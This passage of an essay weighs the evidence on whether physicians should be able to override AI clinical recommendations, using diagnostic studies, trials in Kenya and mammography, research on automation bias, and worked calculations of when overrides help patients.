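The same researchers gave a related model, o1-preview, several sets of written cases. TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* reports that the model scored 48.4 percentage points above physicians who used conventional resources on five cases about what to do next for a patient. On six older diagnostic cases, its lead of about 20 points was not statistically significant. The model was also not significantly better than senior physicians at listing the "cannot-miss"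 diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a doctor must consider early. This last result deserves more attention than it has had, because missing one of these conditions can kill the patient.

The emergency comparison is good evidence about diagnosis from a written record but weaker evidence about emergency care, because the two physicians were giving second opinions on patients they never saw. Every patient was also ill enough to be admitted, so the results show little about how well the model separates the seriously ill from those who can go home. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often concern urgency, immediate treatment and where to send the patient, more than the exact diagnosis. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told Narang, for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026), that the models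 are very good at using information a physician has already gathered but poor at the rest of the investigation, such as examining the patient, noticing a hesitation in his voice or telephoning other people.

### The argument in *JAMA*

The *JAMA* article mentioned earlier, published in August 2026, defends a much bolder version of premise 2. Its authors were Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; Neal Khosla, who runs the online clinic Curai Health; and his father Vinod Khosla. They were answering the medical associations and Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, who had predicted that the best care would come from physicians aided by AI and that AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". In the opening that Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians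 as the Best Medical Care?* reproduces, they claim that AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) describe the main evidence for each:

- Gathering information. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians judged how well Google's medical chatbot AMIE and human doctors drew out patients' complaints. They rated AMIE favourably 97 per cent of the time and the doctors 50 per cent.
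- Listing possible diagnoses. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases. Twenty specialists in internal medicine managed 15.9 per cent on 302 of those cases.
- Choosing tests. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, at 19.1 per cent lower cost per case. The physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
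- Prescribing treatment that follows guidelines. AMIE prescribed appropriately in 90 per cent of simulated cases and primary care physicians in 37 per cent.
- Managing chronic disease. In a small randomized trial from 2023, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days. Patients whose physicians adjusted the dose took more than 56.

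Emanuel and his co-authors expect the gap to widen as models improve and physicians lose skills they no longer practise. They also accept premise 3, arguing that once AI is consistently better at a task, a physician who corrects it will tend to make care worse. They conclude that AI alone will probably provide better care at these five tasks than physicians do, whether or not the physicians use AI, and that it will be ready for some real workflows by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians, and they acknowledge that surgery and childbirth still need human hands.

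Of the five examples, only the insulin trial followed patients through treatment. The others compare how well people and programs handle prepared cases, sometimes without letting physicians consult a book or a colleague, as they normally could in a hospital. The insulin result is therefore the most relevant to binding recommendations. It concerns a narrow task with a measurable goal, like the intensive-care program that Morris and his colleagues developed.

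The age of the evidence also matters. As epocrates points out, Emanuel and his co-authors dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But newer models have since replaced GPT-4, o1-preview and o3 as well. These newer models will probably score higher on the same tests. That would support the claim about accuracy, but higher scores on prepared cases would not show how patients would fare.

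Two of the four authors stand to gain if readers believe them. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, whose models supply some of the evidence, and has also invested in Curai. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports that Curai's mission is to prove that AI can outperform people at medicine's core cognitive work. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and he finds the central claim entirely plausible. Emanuel was initially skeptical and spent years telling Khosla that doctors' work was too complex for machines, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. The authors' interests are a reason to check which studies they chose and how they described them. Such a check turns up the mismatched case numbers and restricted physicians discussed above.

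*Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, a later essay by Khosla and a co-author, rejects the medical societies' view that doctors must always have the final say, but it asks only for willingness to experiment with AI in control. That policy is milder than the four-step argument's conclusion. Someone who doubts premise 2 could still support such an experiment, since it would test the premise.

### What the critics dispute

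According to TecnoAndroid, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), responded to the essay by objecting that many of the studies were simulations without blinding and that not all of them supported the claim. The complaint about blinding is fair for much of the evidence, but not for the Boston comparison, which was blinded and used real records.

Whyte also argued that medicine is more than a set of tasks. "Is simply performing a diagnostic test the practice of medicine?" he asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, and answered no. A framework published that month by the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society makes physicians responsible for balancing risks and for fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals. A supporter of limits can agree with this and still want one task, such as calculating an insulin dose, taken out of physicians'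 hands. The AMA's reply works only where the task cannot be separated from the rest of the physician's work. Choosing a cancer treatment often can't be separated in this way, because the right choice depends on what the patient wants, but adjusting a drip usually can.

Whyte also asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many people would not, and a hospital has reason to respect that preference, but it is not evidence that human doctors get better results.

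Wachter concedes more than Whyte does. He agrees that AI will often beat physicians when it receives a curated set of facts, and that physicians may then get in the way. His original objection was that patients don't know which facts matter. He cited an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when lay people consulted it than when it received written cases. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who point out that the lay people in that study were passing on somebody else's symptoms. One of them reported "the worst headache of my life" as a bad headache. Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that a real patient would have told the AI directly how bad the headache was.

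Their better evidence is a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits. An AI system questioned each patient in a written chat and recommended treatment. Physicians, who had access to the AI's advice, then saw the patients and made worse recommendations than the AI. This shows that an AI system can sometimes collect the facts it needs from real patients. However, the study compared only recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the patients would have recovered faster on the AI's advice.

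Wachter now accepts that AI will eventually learn to assemble an accurate account of a messy case. He still disagrees with Emanuel and Baker-Butler about the value of everything else physicians do. He compares physicians to doormen, who survived the automatic door because they also take in parcels and listen to complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping doormen kills no one, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. They prefer a comparison with cars, and claim that human drivers with automatic safety features still kill 70 per cent more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. That comparison reveals a weakness in their case, because it is based on deaths, which hardly any of the studies they rely on measured. Emanuel himself told Southwick that few of the studies took place in real clinical situations and that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose.

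According to a reply posted beneath Prasad's article, in nearly every study where a model beats physicians, somebody has first checked and edited the facts of the cases. Real records contain old mistakes that later notes repeat, and the reply's writer had seen one that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening. When the facts are already correct, a physician has little to fix and so appears useless. This objection applies most strongly to studies that use polished teaching cases. It applies less to the Boston study, which took its text straight from the hospital's records, although the doctors and nurses who wrote that text had already decided what to ask and what to leave out.

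### From accuracy to welfare

Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, considers the *JAMA* essay from the perspective of quality improvement, which tries to make hospitals better by measuring what they do. The field distinguishes processes of care, such as ordering the right test, from outcomes, such as survival. Ranji says decades of this work taught its practitioners that a hospital can improve its processes without making its patients healthier. Taking histories, making diagnoses and following guidelines are all processes, and he thinks the case for AI risks repeating the mistake of assuming that better processes will lead to better outcomes.

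His example is a trial in Kenya, which NIHR Birmingham BRC describes as one of the first randomized trials to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. The tool, AI Consult, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background while clinicians typed their notes, and showed a green, yellow or red signal when it checked a diagnosis or treatment. In an earlier study of about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, Muriuki (2025) reports in *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) discloses that several of the researchers worked for Penda Health, which runs the clinics.

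The randomized trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Independent experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed in 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and in 2.0 per cent of the others. After statistical adjustment, the estimated odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Epocrates reports that reviewers who did not know which group a record came from still rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool.

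This supports Ranji's warning but does not refute premise 2. The trial compared clinicians who had AI's help with clinicians who did not, so it did not test the AI's decisions on their own. Emanuel could reply that the clinicians were free to ignore good advice. Treatment also failed so rarely that even a useful tool had little room to show a benefit, and two weeks is too short to reveal the effects of improvements such as better blood pressure control. The clinicians were clinical officers, though, who have less training than physicians, and this should, if anything, have made it easier for the tool to help.

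An accurate recommendation can still be harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers an earlier period at 16 Kenyan clinics, in 2024, when physicians reviewed 1,469 records. The system's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99 per cent of them, but the reviewers found an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8 per cent, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. A study that measured only agreement with guidelines would have missed them. In Blaze Media's *AI doesn’t know you, but a good physician does* (2026), an internist adds that guidelines themselves often rest on moderate or weak evidence. His demand for placebo-controlled, double-blind trials goes too far, since there is no placebo for a diagnosis, but he is right that following a guideline is at best an indirect sign of good care.

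Diagnostic accuracy is even less directly tied to a patient's welfare. A more accurate diagnosis helps a patient if it changes the treatment, the new treatment works and the patient is willing to have it. In the Boston study, the model's advantage was largest at triage and had nearly disappeared by admission, at least against the better physician. Its benefit to patients would therefore depend on how much the hours between triage and admission matter, which could be a great deal in a stroke and not at all in a slow-growing cancer. A model can also do harm even when its diagnosis is correct. In a press release that TechTarget quotes, Peter Brodeur warned that it might suggest unnecessary tests as well. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, Rajiva Gupta, a consultant in India, cites MIRA, an autonomous system that correctly diagnosed 87.8 per cent of 311 simulated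 cases, against 78.1 per cent for physicians. He observes that a correct diagnosis doesn't settle whether a patient can afford or tolerate the treatment, or even wants it.

Breast screening provides the best evidence that an algorithm's accuracy can lead to results that matter to patients. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and it marked suspicious areas for them. With AI, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

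The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors find after a normal screening result and before the next appointment or within two years. These tend to be aggressive, so they matter more to women than a radiologist's score on a set of test images. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The plausible range ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, just inside the researchers' limit of a 20 per cent increase. The trial therefore shows that AI support was not much worse on this measure, and perhaps better. The phrase "Fewer missed cancer cases", in the title of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, correctly describes the count of 82 with AI against 93 without, but suggests more certainty than the statistics allow. Screening with AI found a significantly larger share of the cancers present, 80.5 per cent against 73.8, without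 more false alarms.

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial supports letting software decide which images need a second reader, which takes a small decision away from physicians, but it does not support making the software's reading binding. Eric Topol, in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, regards medical imaging as the area where randomized trials have best confirmed AI's value. Yet even in this area, the *JAMA* essay itself recommends keeping the physician.

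### The average patient and this one

Premise 1 concerns what a physician owes each patient, but every figure above is an average, which can hide benefits to individuals. A Kenyan clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. The trial's result is compatible with some children benefiting in this way, if they were few or if the tool's bad advice harmed other patients.

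An average can also hide harm to a recognizable group. According to Medical Economics, a few recent studies found that physicians did as well as AI or better, including in diagnosing paroxysmal atrial fibrillation (an intermittent irregular heartbeat) and in cases with atypical features. If a program does better than physicians on typical cases but worse on atypical ones, premise 2 is true for most patients but not all. A hospital could respond by making the recommendation binding only in typical cases, but someone has to decide which cases are typical. If the physician decides, she regains much of the discretion that the rule took away. If the program decides, it may misclassify the patients for whom it is least accurate. A list of exceptions avoids this problem only if anyone can check whether an exception applies, as with pregnancy.

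Premise 2 therefore has to be judged separately for each task and each kind of patient. At present, the evidence for it is good for some narrow tasks with measurable goals, especially insulin dosing. For diagnosis by language models, there is strong evidence on accuracy from written records but little on patient outcomes.

### Unwanted variation between physicians

A second argument for limits applies even if the algorithm is no better than a typical physician. Morris and his colleagues complained that patients with the same condition receive different care depending on who is on duty. If two patients have the same medical facts and wishes but are treated differently, one of them is probably getting the worse treatment.

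In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, physicians with conventional resources had a median score of 34 per cent on the five cases about what to do next, and the middle half of the scores ran from 23 to 48 per cent. Some of this spread arose because some cases were harder than others. But all the physicians worked from the same written cases, so they could not have been responding to differences in the patients that only they could see.

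Variation can do harm even when physicians are right on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best rate for an insulin drip is 5 units an hour. One physician always sets 7 and her colleague always sets 3, while a program always sets 6. The physicians' average is exactly right and the program's is 1 unit too high, yet every patient gets closer to the best rate with the program. If the danger grows with the square of the error, as it might when a dose twice as far out is more than twice as dangerous, then

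average harm = (average error)² + variance.

The physicians score 0 + 4 = 4, and the program scores 1 + 0 = 1. A hospital that compared only average doses would have chosen the physicians.

The calculation assumes that the program gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts. This is true of programs built from fixed rules but may not be true of language models, so Brodeur and colleagues generated 100 answers to each of their questions about probabilities and studied the spread. A hospital that adopts a language model to reduce variation has to check that the model does reduce it.

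A consistent program also repeats its mistakes with every patient. If the program in the example always set 9, its average harm would be 16, four times the physicians'. A similar problem can arise in practice. The NICE-SUGAR trial discredited a low blood-sugar target, and the more faithfully a program followed that target, the more patients it would have exposed to the risk.

Large errors account for most of the harm in this calculation, so a hospital could prevent much of it without making the recommended dose binding. It could let physicians choose freely within, say, 1 unit of the recommended rate and require a second physician's agreement beyond that. In the example, the physicians would then set 7 and 5 without asking anyone, and their average harm would fall from 4 to 2. That is still worse than the program's 1, but the physician who knows about the planned stop in feeding would still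 have some freedom to adjust the rate for it.

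## Whether the physician's override helps or harms patients

A physician who knows that a patient's tube feeding is about to stop has a good reason to reject the insulin dose an algorithm recommends. This is consistent with the argument from beneficence. Its third premise is only that physicians do not improve an algorithm's decisions overall by revising them, which can be true even if some overrides save lives, as long as others do at least as much harm. To test the premise, researchers have to find out how often physicians override good recommendations as well as bad ones.

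### Broken legs, real and imagined

The standard example of a justified override is Meehl's professor. A formula predicts that he will go to the cinema, but he has just broken his leg. The formula ignores broken legs because they are rare, and whoever built it had too little data to include them. A broken leg is also easy to verify, and hardly anyone goes to the cinema on the day they break one.

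The planned stop in feeding comes close, since the program lacks this fact and any nurse can confirm it, though its effect on blood sugar is less certain. Another physician might lower the recommended dose because the patient "looks frail". Frailty is common and hard to measure, and a program that uses age, weight and kidney function has already accounted for much of it, so the physician would be counting that part twice.

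Physicians see too many exceptions to the algorithm's recommendations, partly because every patient is unusual in some way, and an unusual detail can seem important without affecting the outcome. They also see only the outcome of the treatment they chose. If a physician rejects the program's recommended dose and the patient does well, she will probably credit her decision, although the patient might have done just as well on the recommended dose.

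A program's mistakes can also make people too suspicious of it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite experiments in which people who saw an algorithm make early mistakes relied on it too little afterwards. Psychologists call the general tendency to reject algorithmic advice algorithm aversion. *Medical Economics* reports that about 75 per cent of studies on the subject have found this aversion, even when people know the algorithm is more accurate than they are. It also reports that the aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

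Experts' reluctance to follow an algorithm is not always a bias, because they are also the people most likely to notice an unusual fact about a patient that justifies overriding it. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) describes a review of 45 studies in which experienced clinicians seemed to gain less from AI support than inexperienced ones, though not consistently. They may have needed the advice less or ignored more of it.

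### How many overrides must be right

Suppose that a program answers a yes/no question, such as whether a patient needs a blood transfusion, correctly for 900 of 1,000 patients. Physicians override 100 of its answers. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always produces the right one, and overriding a right one always produces the wrong one. If 40 of the overrides are correct and 60 are mistaken, the number of correct decisions falls:

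900 + 40 − 60 = 880.

If 60 are correct and 40 are mistaken, it rises:

900 + 60 − 40 = 920.

So when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides help only if more than half of them are correct.

Improving on a program that is usually right is difficult, even for physicians who rarely reject its correct answers. The physicians who caught 40 of the program's 100 mistakes also wrongly rejected 60 of its 900 correct answers. Those 60 were fewer than 7 per cent of the correct answers, but they outnumbered the mistakes caught because the program gave nine times as many correct answers as wrong ones. The overrides therefore raised the total number of errors from 100 to 120.

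A better program makes the problem worse. Suppose its developers raise its accuracy to 990 in 1,000, and the physicians still catch 40 per cent of its mistakes and reject the same share of its correct answers as before. They now make 4 correct overrides and 66 mistaken ones, so 928 of the 1,000 patients get the right decision. To avoid this, physicians have to override less readily as the program improves.

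The rule that overrides help only if more than half are correct applies only to yes/no decisions. With more than two possible diagnoses, a physician may replace one wrong diagnosis with another, which leaves the number of correct diagnoses unchanged. If 100 overrides correct 40 mistakes, introduce 30 new ones and swap one wrong diagnosis for another in the remaining 30 cases, the number of correct diagnoses rises from 900 to 910, even though 60 of the overrides were wrong.

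### When one mistake is worse than the other

Mistakes in medicine are seldom equally bad. Let p be the chance that the algorithm is wrong about this patient, c_f the cost of following wrong advice, and c_o the cost of overriding right advice. If the physician follows the advice, the expected cost is p × c_f. If she overrides it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_o. Overriding is better when the first is larger than the second, which is the same as

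p > c_o / (c_f + c_o).

If the two possible errors are equally bad, the threshold for overriding the program is a 50 per cent chance that it is wrong. In the insulin case, wrongly raising the drip could cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar, while wrongly leaving it alone means another hour or two of high blood sugar. If the first error is four times as bad as the second, the threshold is 1 / (4 + 1), or 20 per cent. The physician should then leave the drip unchanged if she thinks the chance that the program is wrong is above 20 per cent, even if she thinks it is probably right.

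The threshold can also be very high. Suppose a program recommends immediate antibiotics for suspected sepsis. Withholding them from a patient who needs them may kill him, while an unnecessary dose usually does much less harm. If wrongly withholding the drugs is nine times as bad as giving them unnecessarily, the physician should withhold them only if she is more than 90 per cent sure that the program is wrong.

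A hospital judging overrides as a group should also weigh how much harm each kind of mistake causes. If a correct override prevents 4 units of harm and a wrong one causes 1, as in the insulin example, then 100 overrides of which 40 are correct prevent 160 units and cause 60. Patients benefit overall, even though the overrides reduce the number of correct decisions by 20. A study that counts every mistake equally would record these overrides as harmful.

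A program's designers can do this calculation too. If they have already made the program cautious because low blood sugar is dangerous, a physician who subtracts a little more for the same reason may undertreat the patient. The formula also assumes the physician knows p, which is hard for her to estimate when the program's record is better than hers.

### How a less accurate physician can still help

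Suppose the program is right about 900 of 1,000 patients and the physician, working alone, is right about 800. Her overrides could still help some patients if her 800 correct answers include 60 of the 100 patients the program gets wrong. She would then disagree with the program about 220 patients and be right about 60 of them.

If she overrides the program every time she disagrees, she simply replaces its judgement with her own, and the total falls to 800. If she overrides it only for the 50 patients about whom she has the best reasons, and is right about 40 of them, the total is

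900 + 40 − 10 = 930.

This result is better than either the physician or the program could achieve alone. To achieve it, she has to accept the program's recommendation in 170 cases where she thinks it is wrong, including 20 where she is right. Her average accuracy matters less than whether she can tell her good objections from her bad ones, which experiments can test.

### Two baselines

Researchers can compare a physician who uses AI with a physician who doesn't, or with the AI on its own. According to *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, Rodman and Zwaan, in an essay in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, favour asking whether the pair reasons better than a human alone. The answer helps a hospital decide whether to give its physicians the software, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether they should be free to override it, which requires comparing physicians who use the AI with the AI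 alone.

Many people in medical informatics expected a physician working with AI to outperform either one alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls this expectation the field's "fundamental theorem" and notes that recent results contradict it, since AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare*, by contrast, argues that growing evidence shows the pair can do better than either alone. It cites a study in which AI drafts made chest X-ray reports faster to write and more sensitive to disease. That result shows that the drafts helped radiologists, but not that the radiologists improved on the drafts.

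In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combinations tended to gain when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to lose when the AI was more accurate. This makes sense, because people who are worse at a task will often be worse at spotting the AI's mistakes in it.

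The medical evidence is similar. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case over to the other. This finding gives some support for keeping physicians involved, but it concerns how they use the advice and doesn't settle who should have the final say.

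### From GPT-4 to planned collaboration

The best-known medical experiment on this question is now old. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to solve up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the rest only the references. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, an estimated 16 points more than the physicians without AI (plausible range 2 to 30).

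The experiment didn't isolate overrides, so its result doesn't prove that physicians reject good advice, although readers often take it that way. The researchers had refined the prompt that produced GPT-4's own answers, whereas the physicians had to write their own prompts, and 14 of the 50 had used such a model at most once. A physician who asked a narrow question might never have seen the recommendation that would have helped her.

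Several of the same researchers then tried to remove this obstacle. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 physicians the same cases and a customized version of GPT-4. Each physician was to paste in the whole case, and the system listed its diagnoses and next steps, compared them with the physician's and commented on the differences. Physicians averaged 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they saw it second, compared with 75 per cent with conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from the average of either AI-assisted group.

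Most of the gap that Goh and colleagues found may have come from how physicians used the chatbot. Once they saw its full answer, they did about as well as it did. Since they added nothing measurable, this still gives some support to the premise that physicians don't improve on the algorithm, but less to the stronger claim that they make its decisions worse. The trial was small and could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

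Everett and colleagues also found that after physicians received a second opinion from the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The physicians' answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had received them first, and 3 per cent when it had not. The AI may therefore repeat a physician's mistake if she shares her opinion before asking for its own.

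A newer study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), tested treatment plans as well as diagnoses. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 invented patients, one physician per patient, then revised them after reading advice from one of Google's Gemini models. The share of plans that followed the guidelines rose from 50.5 to 70.0 per cent. The revision improved 25.5 per cent of plans and worsened 3.0 per cent. On cases normally handled by specialists, the share following the guidelines doubled from 30.2 to 60.4 per cent. Physicians were more selective on familiar cases, leaving 22.1 per cent of their plans unchanged, compared with 7.5 per cent on specialist cases. One physician rejected advice to start a thyroid drug without first confirming the diagnosis with a test.

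Google funded this study, another Gemini model graded the plans, and there was no comparison group of physicians who revised their plans without AI. The scoring may also penalize good overrides, because a guideline checklist rewards complete answers and language models tend to suggest more tests and referrals than physicians do. If a physician deletes a test because her patient doesn't need it, the grader may count the deletion as an omission. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite a clinic study in which physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than a conversational AI's.

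### Accepting bad advice

None of these experiments controlled how often the AI was wrong. Researchers usually measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, by planting errors in the advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent did so. One group received unaltered recommendations. The researchers inserted serious errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis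 was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

The training did not fully protect the physicians, but they still corrected many mistakes. If each planted error changed the leading diagnosis, someone who copied every recommendation would have got about half of the cases wrong, while the physicians got about a quarter wrong. Their freedom to disagree helped a great deal when the advice was this bad. However, a program that is wrong half the time should never be used on a ward, and physicians who see an error once a month may be less alert than those who see three in an hour.

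In a larger experiment, Kücking and colleagues tested 223 physicians and nurses and again found that accuracy depended on the quality of the advice. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* reports that correct AI recommendations were associated with about tenfold higher odds of a correct diagnosis, while incorrect ones lowered accuracy. When clinicians follow advice this closely, their review provides only a modest safeguard against a poor program.

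Deferring to an algorithm can still do more good than harm when its advice is usually right. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated emergencies needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made more correct decisions when a display summarized the patient's data and recommended an action than when they had no AI support, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone brought no significant improvement, but the results with the two displays did not differ significantly from each other, so the recommendation itself may not explain the benefit.

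Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. In the Kenyan safety review described earlier, clinicians kept roughly four in ten of the AI's harmful recommendations out of the final notes. These figures do not include how many good recommendations they rejected, which would also be needed to judge whether their freedom to disagree helped patients overall.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that keeping a human in the loop relies on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Providing explanations for the AI's recommendations doesn't reliably solve this problem. The review that Vanderbilt University describes found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in incorrect recommendations as well as correct ones.

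### Rejecting good advice

Radiologists provide the clearest example of physicians relying too little, rather than too much, on an algorithm. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and his colleagues tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that the AI alone outperformed 78 per cent of them on a standard measure of separating diseased patients from healthy ones. Yet giving radiologists the AI's assessments did not improve their accuracy on average. Rajpurkar's team concluded that the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight, and called this automation neglect.

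Radiologists gained most when they were unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made their readings worse, a pattern hidden by the average. Rajpurkar therefore proposes that the AI read the images about which it is confident and that physicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. Physicians could then no longer override the AI on the images it reads. This is safe only if the AI's confidence is justified, because when the AI is confident about an image of a disease unfamiliar to it, the image would not reach the physician, who is the person most likely to recognize the disease.

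Zeltzer's study of real consultations is weaker evidence of this mistake. The physicians had access to the AI's advice, but the study did not establish that they looked at it, so their worse recommendations may not have been overrides.

Physicians accept too much bad advice in some experiments and reject too much good advice in others. A hospital that simply urges its staff to trust the program more, or less, will reduce one mistake and increase the other. Some designers make users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Mastrianni and colleagues note that in earlier studies this made people less likely to accept recommendations, whether or not they were accurate. Such a rule increases the number of overrides without increasing the share that are correct.

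A more promising method is to alert physicians to the particular cases where they should be suspicious. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The researchers had again planted errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers based the ratings and colours on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

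The trial is direct evidence that physicians can override more selectively when they have help. That help was warnings from other programs, so the result can support either side. Defenders of discretion can say that physicians used the warnings well. Opponents can ask whether the hospital should have used them to correct the recommendations automatically, which the trial didn't test.

### Which tasks the evidence covers

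The 2026 framework *Trust, Scrutiny, or Collaboration?* sorts tasks by whether the physician or the AI is more accurate and by whether their errors are complementary, meaning that they tend to make mistakes about different patients. The earlier example shows why both questions matter. The physician was right about 800 patients and the program about 900, but she could improve on its results because she knew the answer for 60 of the patients it got wrong. If she had been wrong about all 100, her overrides could not have raised the total above 900, however carefully she chose them.

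When the AI is more accurate and the physician makes the same mistakes plus some of her own, her review can only slow decisions down or make them worse. When the AI is more accurate but she has information it lacks, she should be able to override it in the cases where that information matters. When the physician is more accurate, she should treat the AI's recommendation as a prompt to check her own answer, and making it binding would be hard to defend.

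Diagnosis from a complete written case now looks closest to the first of these situations. The physician and the program are given the same text, so she has no extra information about the patient, and in the trial by Everett and colleagues physicians did not improve on the AI. This result supports the third premise for that task, at least as a claim about averages, and the *JAMA* essay relies on this pattern. But a written case also removes the physician's main advantage, which is access to information that may not be in the record. At the bedside, she may notice that the patient is confused or hear from his daughter that he stopped taking his pills. An experiment that gives the physician and the program the same text cannot show how often such information justifies an override.

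The evidence on chest X-rays favours dividing the images by confidence over applying a single rule to all of them. The evidence on emergencies is limited to one small simulation. These experiments don't offer guidance on decisions that depend on what the patient wants, such as whether to have chemotherapy, because they were scored on the assumption that graders could identify the best answer without asking the patient.

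Most of the experiments also lasted an hour or so. Wang and Baiocchi examined 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice, 149 of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They distinguish the effect of first receiving an algorithm's help from the effect of getting used to it. A short trial would give the wrong impression of a program that helps at first but does harm as physicians stop checking it, or of one that becomes helpful only after they have learned where it fails.

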